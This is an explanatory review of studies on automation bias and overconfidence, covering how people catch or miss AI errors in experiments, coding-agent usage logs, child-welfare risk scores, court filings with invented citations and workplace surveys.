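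People don't always overrate themselves when they use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item test, some after working with an AI assistant and some after working without one. On average, every group underestimated its score, by 0.93 items without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI assistance. The differences between the groups were not significant. So whether AI users overrate themselves probably depends on the task and on what they are asked to predict.

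#### Age and AI literacy in a test with videos

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared people by age, AI use and AI literacy in an experiment on AI-generated videos. They recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 short videos of everyday scenes, half of them made by AI. Participants first predicted how many videos they would identify correctly and how they would rank among 100 American adults. They then said whether each video was AI-generated and how certain they were.

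The researchers used these answers to measure three kinds of overconfidence:

- expecting to get more videos right than one did;
- ranking oneself too high compared with others;
- being more certain about individual videos than one's accuracy justified.

On average, the participants judged their own accuracy well. They expected to get 61.9% of the videos right and got 62.5%, and their certainty about individual videos was also close to their accuracy. But they ranked themselves about 13 places out of 100 too high.

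Older people, heavier users of AI tools and people who rated their AI literacy higher were more overconfident in all three ways. Older people identified fewer videos correctly but didn't lower their opinion of themselves to match. Heavier AI users and people with higher self-rated literacy identified more videos correctly, but their opinion of themselves was higher still.

The result for AI literacy is partly due to how it was measured. People rated their own AI literacy on three questions that focused on detecting AI-generated content, and overconfidence was the gap between how well they thought they could detect it and how well they did. Someone with an inflated view of this ability would tend to score high on both. A test of what people know about AI could give a different result. Xue and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked AI literacy with overestimating oneself, but people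 rated their own literacy in that research too.

The same analysis also bears on the Greek findings, because neither education nor confidence in using digital technology consistently predicted overconfidence. The analysis held self-rated AI literacy constant, so it may have hidden an effect of digital confidence that works through AI literacy. Still, it should have had some chance of detecting a general link between being well qualified or good with computers and being overconfident about AI.

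Luck also complicates any claim about individuals, including the claim that the least able people were the least aware of their limits. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59% of the videos right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. But even if everyone had had the same 62% chance of getting each video right, scores on 18 videos would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the actual figure of about 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore probably unlucky, which they could not have predicted.

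#### Why an overconfident checker can miss fewer errors

Suppose two accountants, Anna and Ben, each check 20 invoices that an AI has prepared, eight of which contain a mistake. Anna finds six of the mistakes and believes she has found them all. Ben finds two and suspects, correctly, that he has missed about six. Only Anna is overconfident, but she misses four fewer mistakes than Ben does.

Their employer should prefer Anna as a checker unless a colleague is available to do a second check. In that case Ben's accurate view of his limits is useful, because he can pass invoices to the colleague, whereas Anna would see no need to. Calibration therefore matters most where people can decide for themselves when to get help, but it can't replace a count of how many mistakes each person misses.

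The video experiment doesn't provide such a count for AI advice, because participants received no advice from AI. They had to decide whether AI had made a video, while a teacher or doctor checking an AI's work already knows its source and has to decide whether it is correct. Xue and colleagues found that people who were overconfident in their answers were slightly more inclined to call videos human-made, which lets AI-generated ones pass unnoticed. This is at most a hint that they would also miss an AI's errors.

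### When overconfident people ignore AI

People who overestimate their own ability can also rely too little on AI. *Knowing About Knowing* reports an experiment in which 249 people answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than the others. Those who underestimated themselves relied on it more appropriately and performed better.

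This is compatible with the finding that AI users overrate their scores, because the two kinds of overconfidence are about different things. A person who overrates her own reasoning sees little need for an AI's advice, so she rejects it. A person who has just used an AI may overrate the answer she produced with it, perhaps because it reads well, which makes her less likely to check it. Someone could show both kinds by ignoring the AI on questions she thinks she understands and accepting its answers to the rest without checking them.

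The dermatologists fit the first description fairly well. Those who were more confident in their first judgement moved less towards the AI's rating, which was partly justified because they also tended to be more accurate. But as a group they were right 64% of the time at first and gave little weight to an AI that they knew to be right about 80% of the time. This would make sense if they believed they were right more than 80% of the time themselves, but the researchers did not ask them. In an experiment where the AI is always wrong, like the one with the Greek teachers, this kind of overconfidence would look like a strength.

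Koch cites research by Ma and colleagues in which people with a more accurate view of their own ability relied on AI more sensibly. Correcting people's view of their own ability might therefore improve how they use AI, and *Knowing About Knowing* tested this.

### Whether training helps people catch errors

Their tutorial showed participants the correct answers to practice questions and explained any mistakes. Participants then judged their own performance more accurately. It is less certain that the tutorial improved how people who had overestimated themselves used the AI. The abstract calls it highly effective in helping them rely on the AI appropriately, but the introduction describes the improvement as limited and not statistically significant.

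The tutorial also helped people who had underestimated themselves to judge their ability more accurately, but afterwards they relied on the AI less appropriately and performed significantly worse. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done led these people to think they were better than the AI. Their low opinion of their own ability had apparently kept them from ignoring good advice. A firm that gave all its staff the same tutorial could therefore improve some people's use of AI and worsen other people's.

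#### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors, as *Augmentation or erosion?* showed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

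The training may still have helped. Skitka's students who learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with the usual training, though they still followed some. To measure the benefit for physicians, researchers would likewise have to compare trained and untrained physicians who receive the same wrong advice.

#### A workshop for French pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, though with teenagers. Of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work, how they fail and how to question their answers, and 40 did not. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with the help of a chatbot.

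For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to put to the chatbot, and the pupils could use it or write their own. The pupils didn't know that half of the suggestions left out important information and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
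| Asked a follow-up after accepting a poor question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted fewer of the poor questions and were twice as likely to ask a follow-up after accepting one. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. This last result is the closest to catching an AI's errors, and it suggests that they learned something more useful than general suspicion. There is weaker evidence that they became better at telling poor questions from good ones, because the workshop's effects on the two kinds did not differ significantly.

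The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable rather than randomising individual pupils, so the classes may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Final scores were only slightly higher with the workshop, and nobody checked whether the benefit lasted longer than two days. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which, according to its title, a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Brief training seems able to change what people do, but these studies don't show that it does so reliably.

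#### Feedback and rewards

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who received neither. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

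The experiment combined feedback with money, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. Feedback would also be hard to provide in many jobs. A teacher who leaves a wrong grade unchanged may never hear about it, and a doctor may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until months later, if at all. Even with immediate feedback and rewards, participants accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

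### Self-ratings and what people do

The French pupils also answered two questionnaires before the science problems. One covered their views of AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and how far they trusted its answers. The other asked how well they monitored their own thinking. Neither predicted how they handled the chatbot, as the correlations with their final scores were close to zero (0.01 and 0.04). With 116 pupils, the study could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.2, but a correlation that weak would be of little use for deciding who needs help.

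Clerc and colleagues are cautious about this result, partly because nobody had validated the questionnaire on AI for pupils of this age. An earlier study using similar science problems found that pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good suggested questions from poor ones, while pupils who said they monitored their thinking were better at it. The later study did not replicate these associations, so self-ratings may predict behaviour in some classrooms and not in others.

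Adults' ratings of their computer skills have a similar weakness. Clerc and colleagues cite research showing that people can overestimate their digital skills. The Greek experiment grouped teachers by such self-ratings, so a teacher could be in the "high" group because she was skilled, because she overrated herself, or because she had only easy tasks to judge by. If the last two were common, the Greek result might apply more to people who rate themselves highly than to people who know about technology.

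In a direct test, researchers would first ask professionals to rate their confidence with technology and, separately, their trust in AI, and would quiz them on how AI systems fail. They would then mix correct and incorrect AI advice and count both the errors people accepted and the good suggestions they rejected. The dermatology experiment came closest, with two measures of technological confidence and both kinds of advice, but it had no quiz and measured trust only after the task. The puzzle and video experiments did not test knowledge of AI either, so none of these experiments can show whether people who understand AI accept more of its errors or fewer.

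## Records of who accepts AI output at work

Researchers could count accepted errors in the experiments on puzzles, grades and diagnoses because they controlled or knew which advice was wrong. But participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and often nothing depends on their answers. Usage logs, which record what people do with software, cover real tasks over months and can include tens of thousands of workers.

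What they usually lack is any record of whether the output a worker accepted was wrong. Without that, an acceptance rate combines the quality of the AI's work with the care of the person checking it:

acceptance rate = (share of output that is right × share of right output accepted) + (share of output that is wrong × share of wrong output accepted)

Suppose a senior programmer gives an AI clear instructions, and 80% of its edits are right. She accepts 90% of the right edits and 20% of the wrong ones, or 76% overall. A junior colleague gives vaguer instructions, and only 60% of the edits are right. He accepts 90% of the right edits and 40% of the wrong ones, or 70% overall. Out of every 100 edits suggested to each of them, she accepts 4 wrong ones and he accepts 16, but a log of acceptances would make her look more deferential.

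### Developers and coding agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. Schulz (2025) summarises the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, on Cursor's own website. Cursor's two main features are Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types, and an agent, which takes a written request and edits the code itself.

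Junior developers were more likely than senior developers to accept code from Tab, but less likely to accept code from the agent. For each additional standard deviation of professional experience, developers accepted the agent's work at a rate about 6% higher relative to the average. If the average developer accepted 50% of the agent's edits, a developer one standard deviation more experienced would accept about 53%.

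The company had expected less experienced developers to accept more from the agent. Schulz suggests three reasons why they didn't:

- experienced developers may be better at using agents, for instance by giving them the right background information;
- they may be more confident that they can judge the agent's code;
- they may give it more clearly defined tasks.

The first and third explanations would mean that experienced developers get better code, so it would be sensible for them to accept more of it. Sarkar also found that experienced developers were more likely to plan before asking for code, which fits these two explanations. The second would mean that they accept code of the same quality more readily, which is a problem only if their confidence is unjustified.

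The evidence on quality is limited to whole companies. After the agent became Cursor's default, companies already using the program merged 39% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes), relative to the trend in companies that weren't using it. The rate at which developers later reversed merged code did not change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly, so the additional code doesn't seem to have been much worse. But these figures don't show whether the reversed code came from junior or senior developers, and some faulty code may have gone unnoticed.

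The difference between Tab and the agent suggests that a result for one tool may not apply to another. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 developers and distinguishes autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Together, the three raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. Accepted code is therefore also a poor measure of finished work. Sarkar studied an early period of agent use, when developers accepted or rejected the agent's edits. With the more autonomous agents of 2026, a developer may instead judge a large piece of work once it is complete.

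Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced developers kept control of AI tools by delegating in detail, while novices struggled between relying on the tools too much and cautiously avoiding them. If so, an average acceptance rate for novices could hide both problems. Feng and Yun also found that company policies limited developers' control more than the developers' own preferences did. A choice recorded in a log may therefore reflect the employer's rules rather than the worker's preference.

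### Approving in advance and stepping in later

Sarkar compared developers by their years of work, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared people by their experience with AI. Its study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Users can approve each action or let Claude approve actions automatically, and they can interrupt it at any time.

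Experienced users gave Claude full automatic approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. According to the Greek Courier's reprint of the study (2026), people who had used Claude for around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is Claude's work in response to one message), and more experienced users in around 9%.

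These results are compatible because users supervise Claude in two ways. Those who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt, while those who approve everything in advance can only step in once Claude is working. Users tend to move from the first method to the second as they gain experience.

An example shows why this doesn't reveal who catches more errors. Suppose Claude takes 100 actions for each of three users, and four of them are mistakes:

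| User | Method | Mistakes stopped | Interruptions | Mistakes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, new | Approves each action | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Jonas, experienced | Approves all in advance | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Priya, experienced | Approves all in advance | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Jonas and Priya, the experienced users, both approve more actions in advance and interrupt more often than Maria does. Jonas lets through fewer mistakes than Maria, while Priya lets through more. Anthropic would need to know which actions were mistakes to tell Jonas and Priya apart.

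The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises how little the interruptions increased. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still did not interrupt Claude in about 91% of turns. Whether that is enough supervision depends on how often Claude made mistakes and how much damage it could do.

The experienced users may also have differed from the average beginner from the start. People who often found Claude unreliable might have given up after ten sessions, leaving long-term users who trusted it more than the average beginner did. And people may have given Claude harder tasks as they learned to use it, which could lead to more interruptions without any change in how carefully they watched.

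Within three months, the time Claude Code worked before stopping in the longest sessions also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45. By late 2026, newer models could complete longer tasks than those in the study, so the shares of sessions and turns may have changed. The distinction between approving beforehand and intervening later still applies.

### Customer-service workers who followed suggestions

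Before coding agents became common, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied around 5,000 customer-service workers in *Generative AI at Work*. An AI system suggested replies during text chats with customers, and workers could use them or write their own. The records show how often workers with different lengths of service followed the suggestions.

At first, workers who had been at the company longer followed fewer suggestions than newer workers. Sarkar found the opposite for coding agents but a similar pattern for Tab, which also offers text for a person to accept. Over the following months, all groups followed the suggestions more often, and the gap between them closed.

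New workers had a good reason to follow the system. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* notes that, according to the researchers, it passed on the know-how of the company's most productive workers, which helped newcomers improve faster. A beginner who copies its suggestions may well give customers better answers than she could write herself, while a veteran who already writes such answers has less to gain.

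The rise among veterans is harder to interpret. The adherence figures don't show whether these workers learned that the suggestions were good or became less careful about checking them. Length of service is also an imperfect measure of professional experience, since a new employee may have done the same job elsewhere.

The system used an early GPT model from before ChatGPT. It proposed text, which customers saw only if a worker sent it. A 2026 customer-service agent that can answer customers or issue refunds itself would give workers fewer natural chances to check its output.

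### Call screeners with wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers information that workplace logs usually lack. Call workers there decide whether to open an investigation when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. A statistical model gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. For a time, the model miscalculated some of its inputs, so the workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

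*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have given. Workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

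This is better evidence of people catching errors than any acceptance rate, because nobody had planted the errors and the decisions affected real families. The workers also had their own information, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A teacher or doctor who sees only what the AI has seen may find errors harder to notice.

A score counted as wrong here only if it differed from the one the model would have given with correct inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction for a particular child, and overriding a miscalculated score doesn't guarantee a good decision.

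*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compares workers in the same setting. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also far more likely to open an investigation, even for cases with the same score and similar characteristics.

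The less experienced workers seem to have deferred more, but this doesn't show that they accepted more errors, because agreeing with a correctly calculated score may be good judgement. Senior workers might also have disagreed with the scores because they generally prefer to investigate, without being any better at recognising wrong ones. Comparing how often workers at each level of experience accepted the miscalculated scores would address this more directly.

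The kind of output matters more here than the age of the system. The model gave one number about a family, whereas a 2026 chatbot can produce a written argument for its recommendation. An error could be harder to notice in a persuasive explanation than in a number that looks out of place.

### Court filings with invented citations

Court cases have the opposite gap from usage logs. A lawyer's citation of a judgment that does not exist shows that the AI output was wrong and that the lawyer accepted it, but there is no matching record of lawyers who used AI and removed its errors before filing.

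The main source is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It held 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that most entries are decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. The database marked 116 of these as having led to a professional sanction.

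The number of new cases appears to be falling. The database had 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools were largely responsible. If he is right, the number fell mainly because AI invents fewer citations, and the decline is not evidence that lawyers check more carefully.

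Some of the decline may also be due to delays in adding cases to the database. It grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures suggest that only about 700 of its decisions date from that period. Charlotin evidently adds many decisions some time after the courts issue them, so the latest figures will probably rise.

An invented citation is unusually easy to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free online tool that shows whether an American case exists. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the argument, or that the AI has left out a strong point from an earlier filing, is harder. The database therefore lists many people who skipped a basic check, which is the weak form of automation bias, but it can't show who would catch the harder errors.

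Professionals can keep relying on AI output after somebody points out an error in it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

#### Who appears in the database

Most of the people caught were not lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Of the 100 British entries in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not establish which group makes more errors. Judges were also responsible for eight American entries from 2025 and 2026, according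 to Langham (2026), *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*.

The database doesn't record lawyers' ages, their years in practice or the size of their firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up firm size herself for 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Some cases involved more than one firm, which gave a total of 129:

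| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Large firms appear in these records too. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* describes 42 AI fabrications in a bankruptcy filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-earning American law firms. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, correctly says that the cases occur across firm sizes, but this doesn't mean they are equally common in all of them.

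The only evidence on career stage is Pfefferkorn's mention that one of the five lawyers involved in more than one case had joined the bar in 2024. Researchers could learn much more by looking up when each lawyer joined the bar, which many American states publish. They would still have to establish age and time spent in practice separately.

#### From shares of cases to rates

A group's share of the cases means little unless it is compared with its share of the people who could have made the error. Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small or solo practice, but she also says that such practices dominate the American legal profession. They would therefore make up many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful.

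The comparison also has to use the same unit throughout. Suppose firms with up to 25 lawyers make up 95% of all law firms but employ 65% of the lawyers. These firms look slightly better than average if their 90% share of the firms in the cases is divided by their share of all firms (90 / 95 = 0.95), but considerably worse if it is divided by their share of lawyers (90 / 65 = 1.4).

AI use can change the answer again. In the following invented example, a country has 100,000 lawyers and 100 cases of invented citations:

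| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 35,000 | 65,000 |
| Share who draft filings with AI | 70% | 20% |
| Lawyers who draft filings with AI | 24,500 | 13,000 |
| Cases | 60 | 40 |
| Cases per 10,000 lawyers | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Cases per 10,000 lawyers who use AI | 24.5 | 30.8 |

Younger lawyers account for most of the cases, and their rate per lawyer is almost three times that of older lawyers. But among lawyers who use AI, the younger group's rate is about a fifth lower. Their higher overall rate therefore reflects greater use of AI, not less careful checking.

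Newcomers quite possibly use AI much more than older lawyers. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms for a summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If older lawyers use it less, newcomers have more opportunities to make this kind of error.

The best denominator would be the number of AI-assisted filings rather than the number of AI users, because a lawyer who drafts five filings a week with AI has more chances to miss an error than one who drafts five a year. Clio compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings and gets a tiny rate, but points out that this total includes filings written without AI. It also notes that the database can include only errors that somebody caught.

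Detection may differ between groups too. An invented citation is recorded only if the other side or the court notices it and the court addresses it in a decision. If opponents check the filings of people without lawyers more closely, those people will appear in the records more often even if they make no more errors than others. The same could apply to small firms that face large ones in court.

A higher rate also does not have to mean greater trust in AI. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 filings with invented citations and argue that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage when checking citations. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* said that their limited research subscription had made it hard to find federal cases. A lawyer in a small firm might trust ChatGPT no more than a lawyer in a large one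 does, but have fewer databases and colleagues to help check its output.

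## What workers say about checking AI output

Logs and court records show what people accepted, but rarely whether they checked it first or why they didn't. Researchers can ask workers about this in surveys, and some surveys break down the answers by age, training or confidence. But workers may not describe their own behavior accurately, as the Greek experiment suggested.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

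In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three real tasks, which produced 936 usable examples. Participants said they had thought critically while using the AI in 555 of these (59%).

Critical thinking in this survey covered more than looking for errors, so participants who said they had thought critically had not necessarily checked the AI's answer. A nurse checked an AI-written leaflet on diabetes against her hospital's guidelines, but a teacher described rewriting her instructions to get a better picture of hand-washing. In their written answers, 114 participants described comparing the AI's output with other sources or their own knowledge, and 30 described working on their instructions.

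Participants also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves for each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how each characteristic was related to reporting critical thinking when the others stayed the same. Converted into odds, the results are:

| Characteristic | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task (per point) | −50% | < 0.001 |
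| Confidence in doing the task without AI (per point) | +30% | 0.026 |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output (per point) | +36% | 0.046 |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work (per standard deviation) | +68% | < 0.001 |
| Trust in generative AI overall (per standard deviation) | −1% | 0.97 |

If a worker had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower it to about 43%.

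Confidence in the AI probably reduces checking because people see little reason to check work they think it does well. People who know a task well are more likely to notice a mistake and know how to correct it, which is probably why confidence in oneself has the opposite effect. Some participants who doubted their own ability, for instance to write a legal letter, accepted the AI's version by default. Another 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject.

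A teacher who is confident with technology might trust the AI more, or she might have more faith in her own ability to catch its mistakes. Lee and colleagues did not measure confidence with technology in general, so their survey can't show which is more common. Participants gave all their ratings after finishing the task, and some who hadn't checked the output may have rated the AI highly to justify not checking. The researchers do not claim that confidence caused the difference.

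Many of the reasons participants gave for not thinking critically had little to do with their personal traits. In their written answers, 55 said the task was trivial, 44 lacked time and 11 said checking wasn't their job. A sales representative said he used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results. But 116 participants said they thought critically to avoid bad consequences, including a pharmacist who feared suspension if her training record contained mistakes.

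The survey found no significant differences between age groups, but it included too few older professionals to show much about them. About 72% of participants were under 35, and only 28 were 45 or older. The seven aged 55 or older had about 62% lower odds of reporting critical thinking than those aged 25 to 34, but with so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis did not include education or years of experience.

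### Employees who admit to not checking

A much larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers more older workers. University of Melbourne researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of whom had jobs, between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This includes 24% who said they did so rarely, leaving 42% who did so at least sometimes. The question did not distinguish between output where errors could be serious, such as a medical summary, and output where they matter little, such as a suggested meeting title.

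The researchers did not publish answers to this question by age or training. They combined it with others into an index of "inappropriate and complacent use", which also covers putting company information into public AI tools and hiding AI use. On this index, 65% of employees under 35 reported such behaviour, compared with half or fewer of older employees. The figure was 63% for employees with AI training and 46% for those without. High earners had the highest rate, at 70%. Graduates and managers used and trusted AI more, but the researchers don't list them among the groups with more complacent use.

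The age result seems to agree with the finding that younger Greek teachers deferred more, but the index is a poor measure of deference. A young employee who checks every answer but doesn't tell her manager that she uses AI would raise her age group's score. The age groups also differ from those in the Greek experiment, where "younger" meant under 51.

Younger employees use AI more often, which gives them more chances to do any of these things. Gillespie and colleagues allowed for frequency of use and still found a difference by age, but it was fairly small. Age accounted for about 4% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Their highest category for frequency of use was "multiple times a day", which would group someone who uses AI three times a day with someone who uses it 80 times.

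#### AI training and checking

Employees with AI training reported more complacent use than those without it, but they also reported more checking. Of those with training, 53% said they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without. Critical engagement included verifying the AI's output and considering its limitations.

Both can be true because one measure depends on how many times people rely on unchecked output and the other on the share of output they check. Suppose Nadia uses AI 200 times a month and checks the output 190 times, while Omar uses it four times and checks three. Nadia checks 95% of the output and Omar 75%. But Nadia has relied on unchecked output ten times and Omar only once, so she might answer "sometimes" and he might answer "rarely".

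Gillespie and colleagues also estimated which characteristics predicted critical engagement. AI literacy had the strongest association (0.41), and trust in AI at work had a negative one (−0.24). Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that confidence in evaluating the output was associated with more critical thinking, and confidence in the AI with less.

Employees with more AI knowledge, training and confidence in using AI also trusted it more at work, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.45. If all these figures are on a standardised scale, someone one standard deviation higher in AI literacy would be up to 0.45 standard deviations higher in trust. The combined association with critical engagement would then be about 0.41 − 0.45 × 0.24, or 0.30. On balance, people who consider themselves good with AI say they check its output more, despite trusting it more.

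This is evidence against the idea that confidence with AI makes people careless, but only if respondents described themselves accurately. The survey measured both AI literacy and critical engagement by self-report, so a person inclined to give flattering answers would score high on both. The French pupils' answers about AI and their own thinking did not predict how well they handled a chatbot.

### Confidence among junior staff and young workers

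Young, junior employees are not necessarily the most confident users of AI. TrustedTech, a technology company, surveyed 2,000 British and American employees. Among the British respondents, 44% of junior employees described themselves as confident about using AI in their jobs, compared with 73% of decision-makers (Salivio, 2026, *AI confidence gap opens between senior & junior staff*).

This is weak evidence about confidence, because the article doesn't explain how the company chose the employees or worded the question. It is no evidence about accuracy or checking. Decision-makers may also use AI for different work, such as summarising reports, and may have colleagues who correct the results.

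A larger British survey of 2,900 full-time workers has a similar gap. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reports that 28% worried about being able to identify errors and bias in AI output. Those workers may check more carefully, or they may be bad at checking. The survey also found that 59% of Generation Z workers were comfortable with AI managing or directing aspects of their work, compared with 45% of all workers, but being comfortable with an AI manager doesn't show that someone would let its mistakes through.

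### Canadian adults who overrate their test results

Confident people's accounts of their own checking can be trusted only if they see themselves fairly accurately. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) examined who judges their own basic skills that accurately. Most of the paper concerns simulated Canadians, but an appendix analyses answers from real ones.

After taking an international test of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, 10,455 Canadian adults estimated what percentage of the questions they had answered correctly, choosing one of five ranges from "20% or less" to "81–100%". Das and colleagues looked for people who rated themselves higher than others with similar test scores. They counted the most extreme tenth as overconfident, so the analysis can show which groups overrate themselves more often but not how common overconfidence is.

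About 12% of men and 8% of women fell into this tenth. After allowing for test scores and other characteristics, the odds of being overconfident were about 50% higher for adults with a bachelor's degree than for those who had only finished secondary school. The odds were about 46% higher for adults under 25 than for those aged 35 to 44. From age 25 on, age seems to have made little difference. Among men with a bachelor's degree, the predicted share was 14.6% for those aged 25 to 34 and 14.5% for those aged 55 and over.

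The result for degrees fits the idea that highly qualified people overrate their ability to catch errors, but the test scores may explain part of it. The scores were only estimates, and the researchers note that this weakens the measured link between skill and self-rating. A graduate may therefore rate herself above others with the same estimated score because she is more skilled.

Among people with the same level of skill, use of computers and other digital technology at home was barely related to how they rated themselves. This does not support the idea that familiarity with technology makes people overrate themselves, although the finding is about use of technology rather than confidence with it.

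Das and colleagues use overconfidence as a stand-in for the risk of trusting AI too much; their test did not measure AI use or checking. The groups who overrate themselves also vary by subject. In the earlier study of financial knowledge that they adapted, the typical overconfident person was an older man with a high school education or less. In the experiment with AI-generated videos, older people were more overconfident, but education made no consistent difference. An employer therefore can't assume that people who overrate their reading and arithmetic will also overrate their ability to check AI output.

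### Why surveys can't show who misses errors

Gillespie and colleagues found that 56% of employees who used AI said they had made mistakes at work because of it, but people can report only the mistakes they know about. Suppose Elena and Ivan are translators who each receive 20 wrong translations from an AI. Elena corrects 15, sends the other five to clients and finds three of those when she rereads her work. Ivan corrects five, sends the other 15 to clients and never rereads anything. Elena will say that AI has led her to make mistakes and Ivan will say it hasn't, although he sent clients three times as many wrong translations.

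National figures could mislead in the same way. In the same survey's Australian results (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 57% of workers said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, compared with 66% worldwide. Yet 59% said they had made mistakes because of AI, compared with 56% worldwide. Australians may make more mistakes despite checking more, or checking may help them notice more of their mistakes. The difference in reported mistakes is also small enough to be chance.

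Comparisons between age groups have another problem, because people use AI for different tasks. In this invented example, younger and older lawyers take exactly the same care with each kind of document:

| | Share checked by both groups | Younger lawyers' AI documents | Older lawyers' AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine e-mails | 40% | 80 | 20 |
| Contracts | 90% | 20 | 80 |
| Checked in total | | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

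A survey that asked only how often lawyers check AI output would make the younger ones look careless. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask younger and older lawyers about the same tasks, with the same consequences for mistakes. Lee and colleagues came closer than most by asking about particular tasks, but participants chose which ones to describe.

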